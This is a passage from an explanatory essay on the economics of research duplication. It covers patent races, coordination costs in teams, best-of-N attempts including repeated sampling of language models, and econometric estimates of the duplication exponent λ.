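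Reducing the reward for research would be a poor way to prevent duplication, because it would also discourage work on harder problems. In the nine-firm race, a prize of 30 instead of 100 would attract exactly two firms, the best number if the discovery is worth 100. But suppose another discovery is also worth 100 and costs 10 to attempt, and a firm has only a 0.02 chance per year of making it. One firm's attempt is worth 28.6 to society, which is more than it costs. A firm would try for a prize of 100, but no firm would try for a prize of 30, because its chance of winning would be worth only 8.6.

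## How much does coordination cost as research teams grow?

Rival companies that repeat each other's work could in principle avoid the waste by merging into one team. That team would then have to agree on who does what, keep everyone informed and fit the results together. Reducing the effort wasted between teams through independent discoveries and patent races often increases coordination overhead within teams, and vice versa.

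### Communication and training

In the 1960s Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's computers. When the project fell behind he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he stated what programmers now call Brooks's law: "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification, but his reasons for it apply to most kinds of teamwork.

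Coordination takes more time as a team grows, partly because more pairs of people need to talk to each other. If everybody on a team of n people has to stay in touch with everybody else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five people form 10 pairs, ten people form 45 and fifty people form 1,225. Suppose each pair needs half an hour of a 40-hour week. On a team of ten, each member has 35.5 hours left for other work, so the team gets as much done as 8.9 people with no overhead. A team of forty gets as much done as 20.5 people. A forty-first member adds nothing, and on a team of 81 nobody has any time left for other work.

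Large teams reduce the need for coordination by limiting who talks to whom. Forty people form 780 pairs, but if they split into eight groups of five and only the leaders talk across groups, there are 108 links. But a programmer in one group may not know that another group has already solved the same problem, so work can be duplicated within a large team as it is between separate teams.

Newcomers also need training, which takes experienced people away from the project. Suppose ten programmers need two more months to finish, and their manager hires five more. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced programmer's time. By then the team has done 15 of the 20 person-months of remaining work, so it finishes about ten days late. If the project had four months to go, the same five hires would let the team finish about ten days early.

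Training new members takes more effort the faster a team grows, and none once the team stops growing. A field that expands suddenly may therefore seem to have a low λ for a year or two, even if it loses little to crowding in the long run.

### Steps that have to wait

Serial depth limits a project even if communication and training cost nothing. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967. If s is the share of a job that must happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n workers, Amdahl's law gives the speedup as

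1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a project would take one person 100 months, with 10 months of steps that must be done in sequence and the rest evenly divisible, ten workers can finish it in 19 months, 5.3 times as fast. A hundred workers need 10.9 months, 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand need 10.1 months. The last 900 workers save less than a month in total because the sequential steps limit the speedup to tenfold, and a hundred workers already come close to that limit.

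Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same size. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually run larger problems. If the sequential steps still take 10 months and a hundred workers then each do 90 months of parallel work, they finish in 100 months a project that would take one person 9,010 months, a speedup of 90. Research resembles both cases. A series of clinical trials limits how soon a particular drug reaches patients, but it doesn't limit how many drugs are in trials at once. Trammell also treats the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel as dependent on technology, which can improve.

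### Why larger teams can still pay

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, explain team size as a tradeoff between the benefits of specialization and the costs of coordination. On a larger team, each member can learn a narrower set of tasks and do them better. A team is at its best size when the gain from further specialization would just equal the added cost of coordination.

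To take made-up numbers, suppose specialization lets each member of a team of n produce 10√n, and coordination costs each member n.

| Team size | Output per member | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 21 | 189 |
| 25 | 25 | 625 |
| 49 | 21 | 1,029 |
| 81 | 9 | 729 |

Each member's output rises as a team grows to 25 members and falls beyond that, although total output keeps rising until the team has 56 members.

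With fifty researchers, two teams of 25 would produce 1,250 if they never repeated each other's work, while a single team of fifty would produce about 1,036. Merging the teams would therefore increase output only if duplication would otherwise waste more than 17 per cent of their combined output. In Hill and Stein's protein data, losing teams made up only about 7 per cent of projects, even with the early losers included. If that rate applied here, two separate teams would still produce more than one merged team, despite the duplication.

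So coordination overhead doesn't have to lower λ for a field. A field that doubles its workforce by doubling the number of 25-person teams loses no more per person to coordination than before, and only duplication between the teams reduces the gain. Overhead matters more when the work can't be divided into separate projects. For example, the physicists who build a large particle detector can't split into a hundred groups that each build a small one.

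Becker and Murphy also argue that the best team size increases as knowledge grows, because there is more to specialize in. In the example, if the gain from specialization rises by a fifth, from 10√n to 12√n, the best size rises from 25 to 36. Scientific teams have been growing for decades, which is what we would expect from their argument if coordination hasn't become much harder.

### The dispute over open-source software

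Open-source projects offer unusually detailed evidence on team size because they keep a permanent public record of every commit, a set of changes that a programmer submits together. But researchers at ETH Zurich have used these records to reach opposite conclusions.

*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) divided the history of 164 projects into five-day periods and compared the number of commits in each period with the number of people who made them. On average, commits rose as the number of active programmers to the power 4/3, so twice as many people made 2.5 times as many commits. If commits measured progress and the same relationship held in research, λ would be above 1.

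Two years later Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer studied 58 projects and found the reverse. They measured output by the number of characters changed as well as by commits, and they counted as team members everybody who had made a commit in the previous 295 days. According to Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, a reply to that study, commits per team member fell as team size to the power −0.75. Doubling a team would then raise its total commits by only 19 per cent. (Maximilien Ringelmann was a French agricultural engineer who found that people contribute less individually as their group grows.)

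The disagreement seems to come more from the methods than from the choice of projects, though the projects did differ. Scholtes and his colleagues picked only projects with more than 50 contributors, while most of those in the earlier study had fewer. Sornette and colleagues had found the effect mainly in projects with no more than 30 to 40 programmers. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) applied both methods to both sets of projects and found that the method made much more difference than the projects did. The table gives the number of projects in which output rose more than proportionally with team size.

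| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. They could reproduce Sornette's results only by discarding every period in which team size and output had no statistically significant relationship, which removes many of the weak relationships. Without this filter, the number of projects with less than proportional output rises from 4 to 30. Scholtes's method includes the first days of a project, when one or two founders often upload a lot of code they wrote earlier, which makes small teams look very productive. Leaving out the first 330 days raises the number of projects with more than proportional output from 29 to 76. With both corrections, the two methods still disagree about many projects.

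The two definitions of a team probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. If a project has ten regular programmers and ninety people who each fixed one bug last year, Scholtes's method counts a team of a hundred. Most of them do nothing in a typical week, so output per member is bound to look low. Sornette's method counts only the people active in a given five-day period. More people are active just before a release, and each makes more commits, but this doesn't mean they make each other more productive.

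Maillart and Sornette object that averages are misleading when a few people do most of the work. If the share of programmers who make more than x commits falls as 1/x^μ, with μ below 1, the most prolific of n programmers makes roughly n^(1/μ) commits and accounts for much of the total. At μ = 0.75, total commits grow roughly as n^(4/3), matching the exponent that Sornette and colleagues observed. Larger groups would then produce more commits per person because they are more likely to include an exceptional programmer, even if nobody collaborates. A laboratory that already knows who the best people are and hires them first wouldn't benefit in this way.

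Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, provide the best of these estimates because they deliberately sampled projects of every size. Their 201 projects had between 2 and 1,711 members and more than three million commits in total. Across eight measures of output, from commits to the complexity of the code, total output grew in proportion to team size raised to a power between 0.66 and 0.80. Doubling a team therefore raised its output by 58 to 74 per cent. Team size alone explained only 2 to 11 per cent of the variation in output per member, and many large teams produced more per member than small ones.

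Gote and colleagues also found that output per member was lower in teams where people more often edited code that somebody else had written, as we would expect if they first had to understand it. An earlier analysis, *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), also links falling productivity to the number of colleagues whose code each programmer has to revise. But in the larger sample, programmers who edited the code of more colleagues produced more. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling team size reduced output per member by 22 to 30 per cent, compared with 13 to 21 per cent without adjusting for those patterns.

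None of these studies assigned programmers to projects at random. A successful project attracts contributors, and an old one may need more maintenance for reasons unrelated to its size. The results can also depend on the software that extracts the data. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three studies of software development with four such tools, and for one of the three, the results differed enough between tools to change the conclusion. The range of 0.66 to 0.80 is therefore a rough estimate of how code output grows inside one team. It isn't an estimate of λ for a field, because that also depends on what other teams are doing.

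### Team size in science

Counting commits or papers could miss a change in the kind of work teams do. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that small teams more often introduced new directions, while large teams more often developed existing ones.

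Their measure of disruption is based on the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so people stop citing them. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites only the paper itself, −1 if it cites both the paper and any of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The score is the average. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

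However, the score also depends on how many references the paper has. A paper with eighty references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them than a paper with ten, so it tends to score lower, however original it is. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2025) make this criticism in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. In their reanalysis, the negative relationship between team size and disruption is very small, and it becomes positive for papers with eight or more authors. This greatly weakens the claim that large teams are less original. Even the original result wouldn't show that large teams waste effort, because developing an existing idea can be as valuable as having a new one.

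AI may change the best size for a research team. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory in which AI makes research cheaper, so the leader takes on more of it, but AI also does tasks that people used to do. Team size rises at first and may later fall. In fields where AI could eventually do every task except the leader's, team size typically peaks when AI does about nine-tenths of those tasks. Fourie's central forecast for the peak in such fields, which include parts of mathematics, is 2028, but this depends heavily on assumptions about costs and how quickly researchers adopt AI.

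The data do not yet support or refute this forecast. Fourie followed 2,279 senior researchers and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors per paper up to the end of 2025, when AI agents that write code had only just become popular among social scientists. The model also leaves out communication between team members, and the leader's attention is its only limit on laboratory size. Fourie counts authors, so two people directing fifty AI agents would count as a team of two, even if the agents spend much of their time coordinating with each other.

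## What do many independent attempts at one problem add?

Teams that don't work together have no coordination overhead. Several of them can work on the same problem, and whoever pays for them can keep the best result. Computer scientists call this best-of-N, where N is the number of attempts. Most of the work is wasted, but it can still be worth paying for if nobody knows beforehand which attempt will turn out best.

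### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson made this case in 1961 with an example that *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) re-examines. An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40 per cent chance of showing that the design is good. Completing the design then takes another $50 million and 20 months if it is good, or $100 million and 50 months if it is poor. The air force can build several prototypes at once, then complete a good design if it finds one and a poor one otherwise.

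| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0m | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0m | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8m | 46.5 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5m | 43.9 months |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9m | 42.3 months |

The second prototype costs $10 million and cuts the expected cost of completing the aircraft by $12 million. The third raises the total cost by $2.8 million but saves more than four months, so three prototypes are best if each month of delay costs $1 million. Returns diminish steeply, since three prototypes shorten the project by only a fifth compared with one, but a prototype is cheap compared with completing a poor design. Nelson's (1959) RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommends parallel projects most strongly when the technical advance is large, the best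 approach is very uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

Scherer notes that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. Suppose the air force builds one, abandons it if the design is poor, and tries up to two more times. The expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than for any number of simultaneous prototypes, because the air force stops as soon as it finds a good design. But the project takes 65.7 months. This plan is better than building two prototypes simultaneously only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

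Working in a few rounds can provide much of both advantages. In one of Scherer's calculations, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a success is worth $25,000 a year. If all the trials must happen at once, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66 per cent chance of success. With two rounds, the best plan is 87 trials in each, which gives an 83 per cent chance. It needs only about 123 trials on average, because a success in the first round makes the second unnecessary. A third or fourth round adds little profit. The calculation assumes that nobody learns from failed trials, and if people do, working in rounds has a larger advantage.

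### How fast the best result improves

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one success, fifty have a 92 per cent chance and a hundred have a 99.4 per cent chance. The second fifty attempts therefore add only about 7 percentage points.

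Many results vary in quality instead of simply succeeding or failing, and the gain from more attempts then depends on how common exceptional results are. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for 100 attempts, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. If quality follows a Pareto distribution, the chance that an attempt's quality exceeds x falls only as 1/x^α, so extreme results are much more common. The expected quality of the best of N attempts then grows roughly as N^(1/α), as long as α is above 1.

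The table compares a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 and a Pareto distribution with α = 2. An average attempt is worth 100 in both.

| Attempts | Expected best, normal | Expected best, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 | 284 |
| 100 | 150 | 887 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 2,803 |
| 10,000 | 177 | 8,862 |

The last 9,900 attempts raise the best result by less than a fifth in the normal case, but tenfold in the Pareto case. Profits from innovations look more like the Pareto case. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 per cent of all profits in the samples he reviewed. He thinks a lognormal distribution usually fits best. Extreme values are much more common in a lognormal distribution than in a normal one, though sufficiently extreme values are rarer than in a Pareto distribution.

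These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but researchers read the same papers. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes that many of the ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge, as is the problem itself. Suppose that the quality of any two attempts has a correlation of ρ (rho). Each attempt's quality then has a part that all the attempts share and a part of its own. Choosing the best attempt improves only the second part, so if quality is normally distributed, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

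At ρ = 0.75 the gain is half as large. A hundred attempts gain 1.25 standard deviations, about the same as six independent ones, and 10,000 attempts gain only as much as about 23 independent ones. A laboratory in this position would do better to find a few people who think differently than to add thousands of similar attempts. The same problem may arise with AI models that share weights and tend to propose similar ideas.

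### Economic growth as a series of random draws

Samuel Kortum built a theory of growth on best-of-N in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). Each research attempt draws a production technique of random efficiency, and firms use the best technique found so far. The nth attempt has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones, whatever the distribution of efficiencies. So if the total number of attempts grows by 4 per cent a year, a given product improves about once every 25 years, even though the number of researchers keeps rising. Kortum used this to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly level for decades while research employment grew.

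Technology grows at a steady rate in this model only if the distribution has a Pareto tail. The level of technology A is then proportional to K^(1/α), where K is the number of attempts so far. If researchers make L new attempts a year, A grows at a rate of L/(αK), and because K is proportional to A^α, we get

growth rate of A = θ · L · A^(−α)

This is the knowledge production function with λ = 1 and β = α. Ten independent attempts this year produce the same best result, on average, as one attempt a year for ten years, so making them at the same time does not worsen the result. The falling value of one more attempt is therefore a case of ideas getting harder to find. Working in parallel loses only what Scherer describes, the chance to stop after an early success or learn from an earlier failure.

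Best-of-N can still appear to have a low λ when the batch being measured is large compared with all earlier attempts. Suppose a field has already made 1,000 attempts, and measure its progress in doublings of A. Twenty more attempts produce almost twice as much progress as ten. But 2,000 more produce only 1.58 times as much as 1,000, which corresponds to a λ of 0.66, and two million produce only 1.10 times as much as one million, for a λ of 0.14. A sudden, very large increase in research effort would therefore have disappointing results even if the attempts were fully independent, but spreading the same attempts over a longer time would do no better.

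Charles Jones shows in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) that steady growth doesn't require a Pareto distribution. With an exponential distribution, whose extreme values are much rarer, the best of K draws grows only as the logarithm of K, so growth eventually fades if K rises by a constant percentage each year. But Jones treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients, and n ingredients have 2^n possible combinations. Ten ingredients have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have about a billion. Because the logarithm of 2^n is proportional to n, the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. If that number grows at a steady rate, technology does too.

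This solves the mathematical problem but requires enormous amounts of testing. In the model, each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes that researchers have evaluated. With 300 ingredients, there would be more recipes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real researchers must rule out almost all combinations without trying them, and the model doesn't explain how.

### What happens in contests

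As in Loury's patent race, people may try less hard when they have more competitors. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, model a company that posts a problem and pays a prize for the best solution. Earlier economists recommended keeping such contests small, sometimes with only two entrants, so that each would have a good enough chance of winning to justify the effort.

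In one version of the model, solvers can only run experiments and submit the best result. Suppose the prize is $20,000 and an experiment costs $100. Two solvers run 50 experiments each, ten run 18 each, and a hundred run about two each. The total rises from 100 to 180 to 198 but never reaches 200, the number of experiments the prize money would buy. Going from ten entrants to a hundred adds only a tenth more experiments, so the number of entrants would be a misleading measure of research effort.

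In another version, each solver submits a single idea and can't predict what the company will like. If solvers' effort stayed the same, each doubling of their number would raise the expected quality of the best idea by the same amount. Solvers put in less effort as more of them enter, but Terwiesch and Xu find that the gain from variety outweighs this loss. A company should therefore let anyone enter if it cares only about the best idea, but limit entry if it cares about the average idea. Because the company doesn't compensate the losers for their work, a contest that suits it may still waste effort from society's point of view, as in a patent race.

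Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested both effects with data from TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems in 75 minutes. TopCoder divided the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20, gave every room the same problems and ranked programmers within each room. Some who signed up never appeared, so the number of rivals varied for reasons unrelated to the problem. Boudreau and his colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after allowing for differences in skill.

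Across 9,661 such contests, each extra rival lowered the average score by 4.6 points, or about 1.6 per cent. The best score fell by 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The effect on the best score depended heavily on the type of problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single field, such as simple mathematics, and usually had a standard solution method. On these, each extra rival lowered the best score by 5.5 points. On problems that combined several fields, each extra rival raised the best score by about 2 points, although the average still fell.

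This is good evidence that extra attempts are worth more when nobody knows the right approach. The 2-point gain is less certain, because it is the difference between two estimates with standard errors of 2.4 and 3.1 points. Nearly all rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so we also can't infer what would happen with three rivals or a hundred. The loss of effort comes from the incentives of a contest, so a laboratory that assigns its own staff or AI models to a problem would not necessarily see the same loss.

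Contest entrants may also submit the same idea. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, collected 1,368 ideas for products and businesses from students who worked separately, usually on five ideas each. The ideas came in five sets of between 232 and 311. Other students read overlapping lists of these ideas and marked any that were essentially identical. When Kornish and Ulrich required 70 per cent of these readers to agree that two ideas were the same, 87 to 96 per cent of the ideas in each set were distinct. When they required only 50 per cent to agree, 69 to 87 per cent were distinct.

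Kornish and Ulrich used the rate of repetition to estimate how many distinct ideas such students could ever produce, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how often they catch the same one twice. Their estimate was about 1,100 for classroom technology, the narrowest topic, and between 2,000 and 2,700 for the others. Their formula, which is the same as the one for researchers who choose at random among equally good ideas, implies a λ of between 0.87 and 0.96 for sets of these sizes. If ten times as many students had suggested classroom technologies, λ would have fallen to about 0.18, and the students would have found nearly all of the 1,100 ideas.

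The students gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled many others than to unusual ones. This may mean that people often converge on ideas because they are good, in which case the most valuable ideas are also the most duplicated. But the students were rating their classmates' ideas, so they may simply have liked the kind of idea they would have had themselves.

### Asking a language model thousands of times

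A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues tested how much repeated attempts alone could improve performance, measuring coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with a single attempt. These models are now long out of date, but the result made repeated sampling a standard way to use more computing power to improve performance.

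The gain was large, but 250 times as many attempts fixed only 3.5 times as many bugs. Coverage also rose in a regular pattern. On many tests, the negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the share of unsolved problems when that share is small, fell approximately as a power of the number of attempts. This is surprising because 1 − (1 − p)^N implies that the chance of failing on any single problem should fall exponentially. For example, a problem with a one-in-three chance of success per attempt is almost certain to be solved within 20 attempts.

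Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained the discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Each problem does follow the exponential formula, but the problems vary widely in difficulty, and after many attempts only the hardest remain unsolved. For example, suppose the share of problems with a success rate below p is √p. A quarter of the problems then have a success rate below 6 per cent, and one in a hundred has a rate below 0.01 per cent. A single attempt at each problem solves 33 per cent of them, ten attempts solve 73 per cent, a hundred solve 91 per cent and 10,000 solve 99.1 per cent. Every further hundredfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share to about a tenth of its previous level. The power law therefore comes from the mixture of problems in the test, and a different mixture would give a different exponent.

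A model that solves more problems with one attempt at each can solve fewer with a hundred. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models often solved more with many. For example, suppose a trained model has an 80 per cent chance of solving each of 60 per cent of the problems on any attempt, while the original has a 30 per cent chance on each of 80 per cent, and neither can solve the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 48 per cent on average and the original 24 per cent. With a hundred attempts, the trained model solves about 60 per cent and the original about 80 per cent.

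### Recognizing the best attempt

High coverage is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt is correct. When Brown and colleagues gave models 10,000 attempts at mathematical problems, coverage rose above 95 per cent on some tests. But the usual methods of choosing an answer without knowing the solution stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. One such method takes the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, more attempts make this method more likely to choose a wrong answer. Coverage can also include lucky guesses. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one.

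An automatic test helps, but even rare errors in the test matter when correct attempts are also rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of attempts are correct and a test accepts all of these, along with 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Half of the accepted attempts are then wrong. More attempts will eventually produce one that passes, but it will have only an even chance of being right. On a harder problem, where one attempt in a thousand is correct, this chance is 9 per cent. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found this problem in programming tests (*Inference Scaling fLaws*, 2024). Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the standard tests but failed stricter ones, so no number of attempts could make up for their lower accuracy.

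Computers can check formal mathematical proofs almost perfectly, and AI models have become better at checking those written in ordinary prose. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest in which the best human score was 90. The system wrote many candidate proofs, checked each one repeatedly and revised the most promising over several rounds. Because it combined parallel attempts with learning from failure, the score doesn't show how well independent attempts would have done alone.

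Most research ideas have no such check. A laboratory can quickly judge an idea by how promising it sounds, or it can run an experiment, which takes time and computing power. Suppose that the quality of ideas is normally distributed and that quick judgements have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. If the laboratory generates 10,000 ideas and picks the one that sounds best, its choice will on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, half of what perfect judgement would achieve. If it generates 100 ideas and tests them all, the best will average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If it uses quick judgement to choose the 100 most promising of the 10,000 ideas and then tests those, the figure rises to about 3.5. Testing all 10,000 would achieve 3.85 but require a hundred times as many experiments.

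## How large is the duplication exponent in economic estimates?

Repeated discoveries, patent races, coordination overhead and serial steps can all lower the duplication exponent λ, but nobody has measured all of these losses in the same field, so we can't add them up. Economists instead estimate λ directly by comparing the amount of research with its results. Their estimates range from about 0.1 to more than 1, and much of this spread arises because λ is hard to distinguish from β.

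### One growth rate and two exponents

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with progress in the American economy and in individual fields, such as computer chips. They found that research effort had to keep rising to sustain the same rate of progress. For the whole economy, they estimated β at 3.1, assuming that λ is 1. If λ is 0.75, β falls to 2.3 and the equation fits steady growth just as well. Both pairs have the same ratio r, about 0.32.

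Suppose technology had been growing steadily at 1.4 per cent a year, about the American average since 1948, when the country suddenly and permanently doubled its research effort, which then went on growing at its usual pace. Technology would eventually be 25 per cent above its old path whatever the value of λ, because 2^0.32 is about 1.25, but λ would determine how soon it got there.

| λ | β | Immediate rise in the growth rate | Years until half of the gain arrives |
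|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 100% | 13 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 68% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 41% | 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 15% | 82 |

An economist who wants to measure λ therefore needs research effort to change abruptly. American research effort has mostly risen smoothly for decades.

The value of λ also affects how much of the decline in research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, we attribute to crowding and how much to ideas getting harder to find. In a 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues calculated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. If λ is 1, the whole decline comes from ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.5, crowding explains a factor of 4.8 and harder-to-find ideas a factor of 8.5. If λ is 0.2, those factors are 12 and 3.3.

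The data on new drugs are ambiguous in the same way. According to the online appendix by Bloom and colleagues, pharmaceutical research effort grew by 6.0 per cent a year from 1970 to 2015, while the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell by 3.5 per cent a year. The number of new drugs therefore rose by about 2.5 per cent a year. This is consistent with a λ of about 0.4 if drugs were no harder to discover in 2015 than in 1970, or with a λ of 1 if they had become nearly five times as hard to discover. The appendix cites a suggestion by Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu that companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends, which would be a reason to expect a low λ. But a count of approved drugs can't confirm this, because it leaves out the failures.

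### Statistics can't fully separate the two

Fluctuations in growth contain, in principle, some information about λ. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate λ from US data for 1948 to 2014. They found a correlation of 0.974 between research effort and productivity, which makes it very hard to tell which of them changed the growth rate. They calculated that the 67 years of data contain only as much information about the separate exponents as roughly three independent observations.

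Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so values from below zero to almost 3 are compatible with the data. They estimated β at 5.42, with a standard error of 2.51. Yet the ratio r was about 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.06, as long as λ is above zero. The data can't rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. They conclude that anyone who believes that more researchers drove American growth must have other reasons for believing it.

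A poor measure of research effort could explain this weak connection. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property, such as software, books and films, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. College graduates were a much smaller and more selective group in 1949 than in 2015. When Bloom and colleagues assumed that researchers' wages had risen one percentage point a year faster, β fell to 2.5. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.8 would have had the same effect.

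Productivity is uncertain too, because economists can't observe it. They calculate its growth as the part of economic growth that more workers, education and machines don't explain. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of China's productivity growth between 1978 and 2004, one of 3.6 per cent a year and the other close to zero, based on different figures for economic output. Data from several countries vary more than data from America alone, but some of the extra variation comes from errors like this one.

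### Estimates from patents

Most published estimates of λ use patents to measure research output. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists several. Samuel Kortum (1993) compared American patents with research spending and got exponents of 0.12 to 0.3. At those values, doubling research produces only 9 to 23 per cent more patents. Patent equations by Hall and colleagues (1988) gave similar exponents, from 0.16 to 0.34.

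In *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (2000), Michael Porter and Scott Stern compared the number of full-time researchers in wealthy countries with the international patents they obtained. Their direct estimates of the exponent were between 0.39 and 0.48. Allowing for knowledge arriving from other countries widened the range to 0.30–0.85, while allowing for closer ties between countries that share a region, a language or trade gave estimates of 0.20–0.36. The choice of equation therefore affected the estimates at least as much as any difference between countries did.

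Sequeira and Neves statistically combined the estimates from such studies in a meta-analysis and found the average of about 0.2 mentioned earlier. They also found some evidence of publication bias, in which journals or authors favour some results over others. If they favour clearly positive effects, for instance, the published average will be too high.

Random errors in measuring research effort push the estimates down by making effort look less closely related to results than it is. If errors cause 40 per cent of the variation in measured effort, a true λ of 0.5 will appear as 0.3 in a simple regression. The differences between studies fit this explanation quite well. Sequeira and Neves found higher estimates in studies that counted research workers and lower estimates in studies that used population, a very rough guide to how much research a country does. They also found higher estimates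 in studies that used instrumental variables, a method that can remove the effect of random errors by looking only at changes in research with some outside cause, such as a tax credit.

Wages can have a similar effect. If a country doubles its research budget and researchers' pay rises by a quarter as a result, the money buys only 1.6 times as much research. An economist who measured effort by spending would then calculate a λ of 0.68, even if the true λ were 1.

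Estimates were lower, however, in studies that covered only rich countries. Duplication may be worse there, since rich countries do most of the world's cutting-edge research. But rich countries also resemble each other more than countries in general do, so there is less real variation to detect.

### Existing knowledge can take the credit

Another reason to doubt the patent estimates is that they may understate the effect of researchers. These equations usually explain the number of new patents by the number of researchers and the stock of earlier patents, whose exponent is φ, or 1 − β. Earlier researchers produced that stock, so it rises along with the number of researchers. If the estimated effect of the stock is too large, the estimated effect of researchers will be too small.

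For example, suppose that both the stock and the flow of new patents grow by 3 per cent a year and the number of researchers by 4 per cent. The equation then becomes 3 = 4λ + 3φ. If φ is 0.5, λ is 0.375. An economist who overestimated φ as 0.9 would get a λ of 0.075.

This may have happened in published estimates. Porter and Stern's direct equation gave values of φ between 0.84 and 1.19. At the upper end, β is negative, so earlier discoveries would make proportional improvements easier to find, and even a fixed number of researchers would produce accelerating growth. Erdil and colleagues describe Neves and Sequeira's 2018 companion meta-analysis of φ as finding only weakly diminishing returns to existing knowledge. This error would produce a low λ and a high φ, but both values could also be correct.

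Patent counts can also understate progress. A large laboratory might use additional researchers to make each invention better, so its patent count would rise less than its contribution to technology. Changes in the law can raise or lower the count for reasons unrelated to research. For example, a court ruling might lead companies to patent inventions they used to keep secret.

Studies of individual companies have a different problem, because a company's exponent need not match its field's. In the model where researchers choose ideas at random, a small company that doubles its staff gets almost twice as many patents, partly by reaching ideas before its rivals do. Its exponent is close to 1 even if the field is so crowded that λ is 0.2. A low company-level exponent is therefore weak evidence of duplication between companies. It more likely reflects limits within the company or errors in the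 data.

### Values that economists assume

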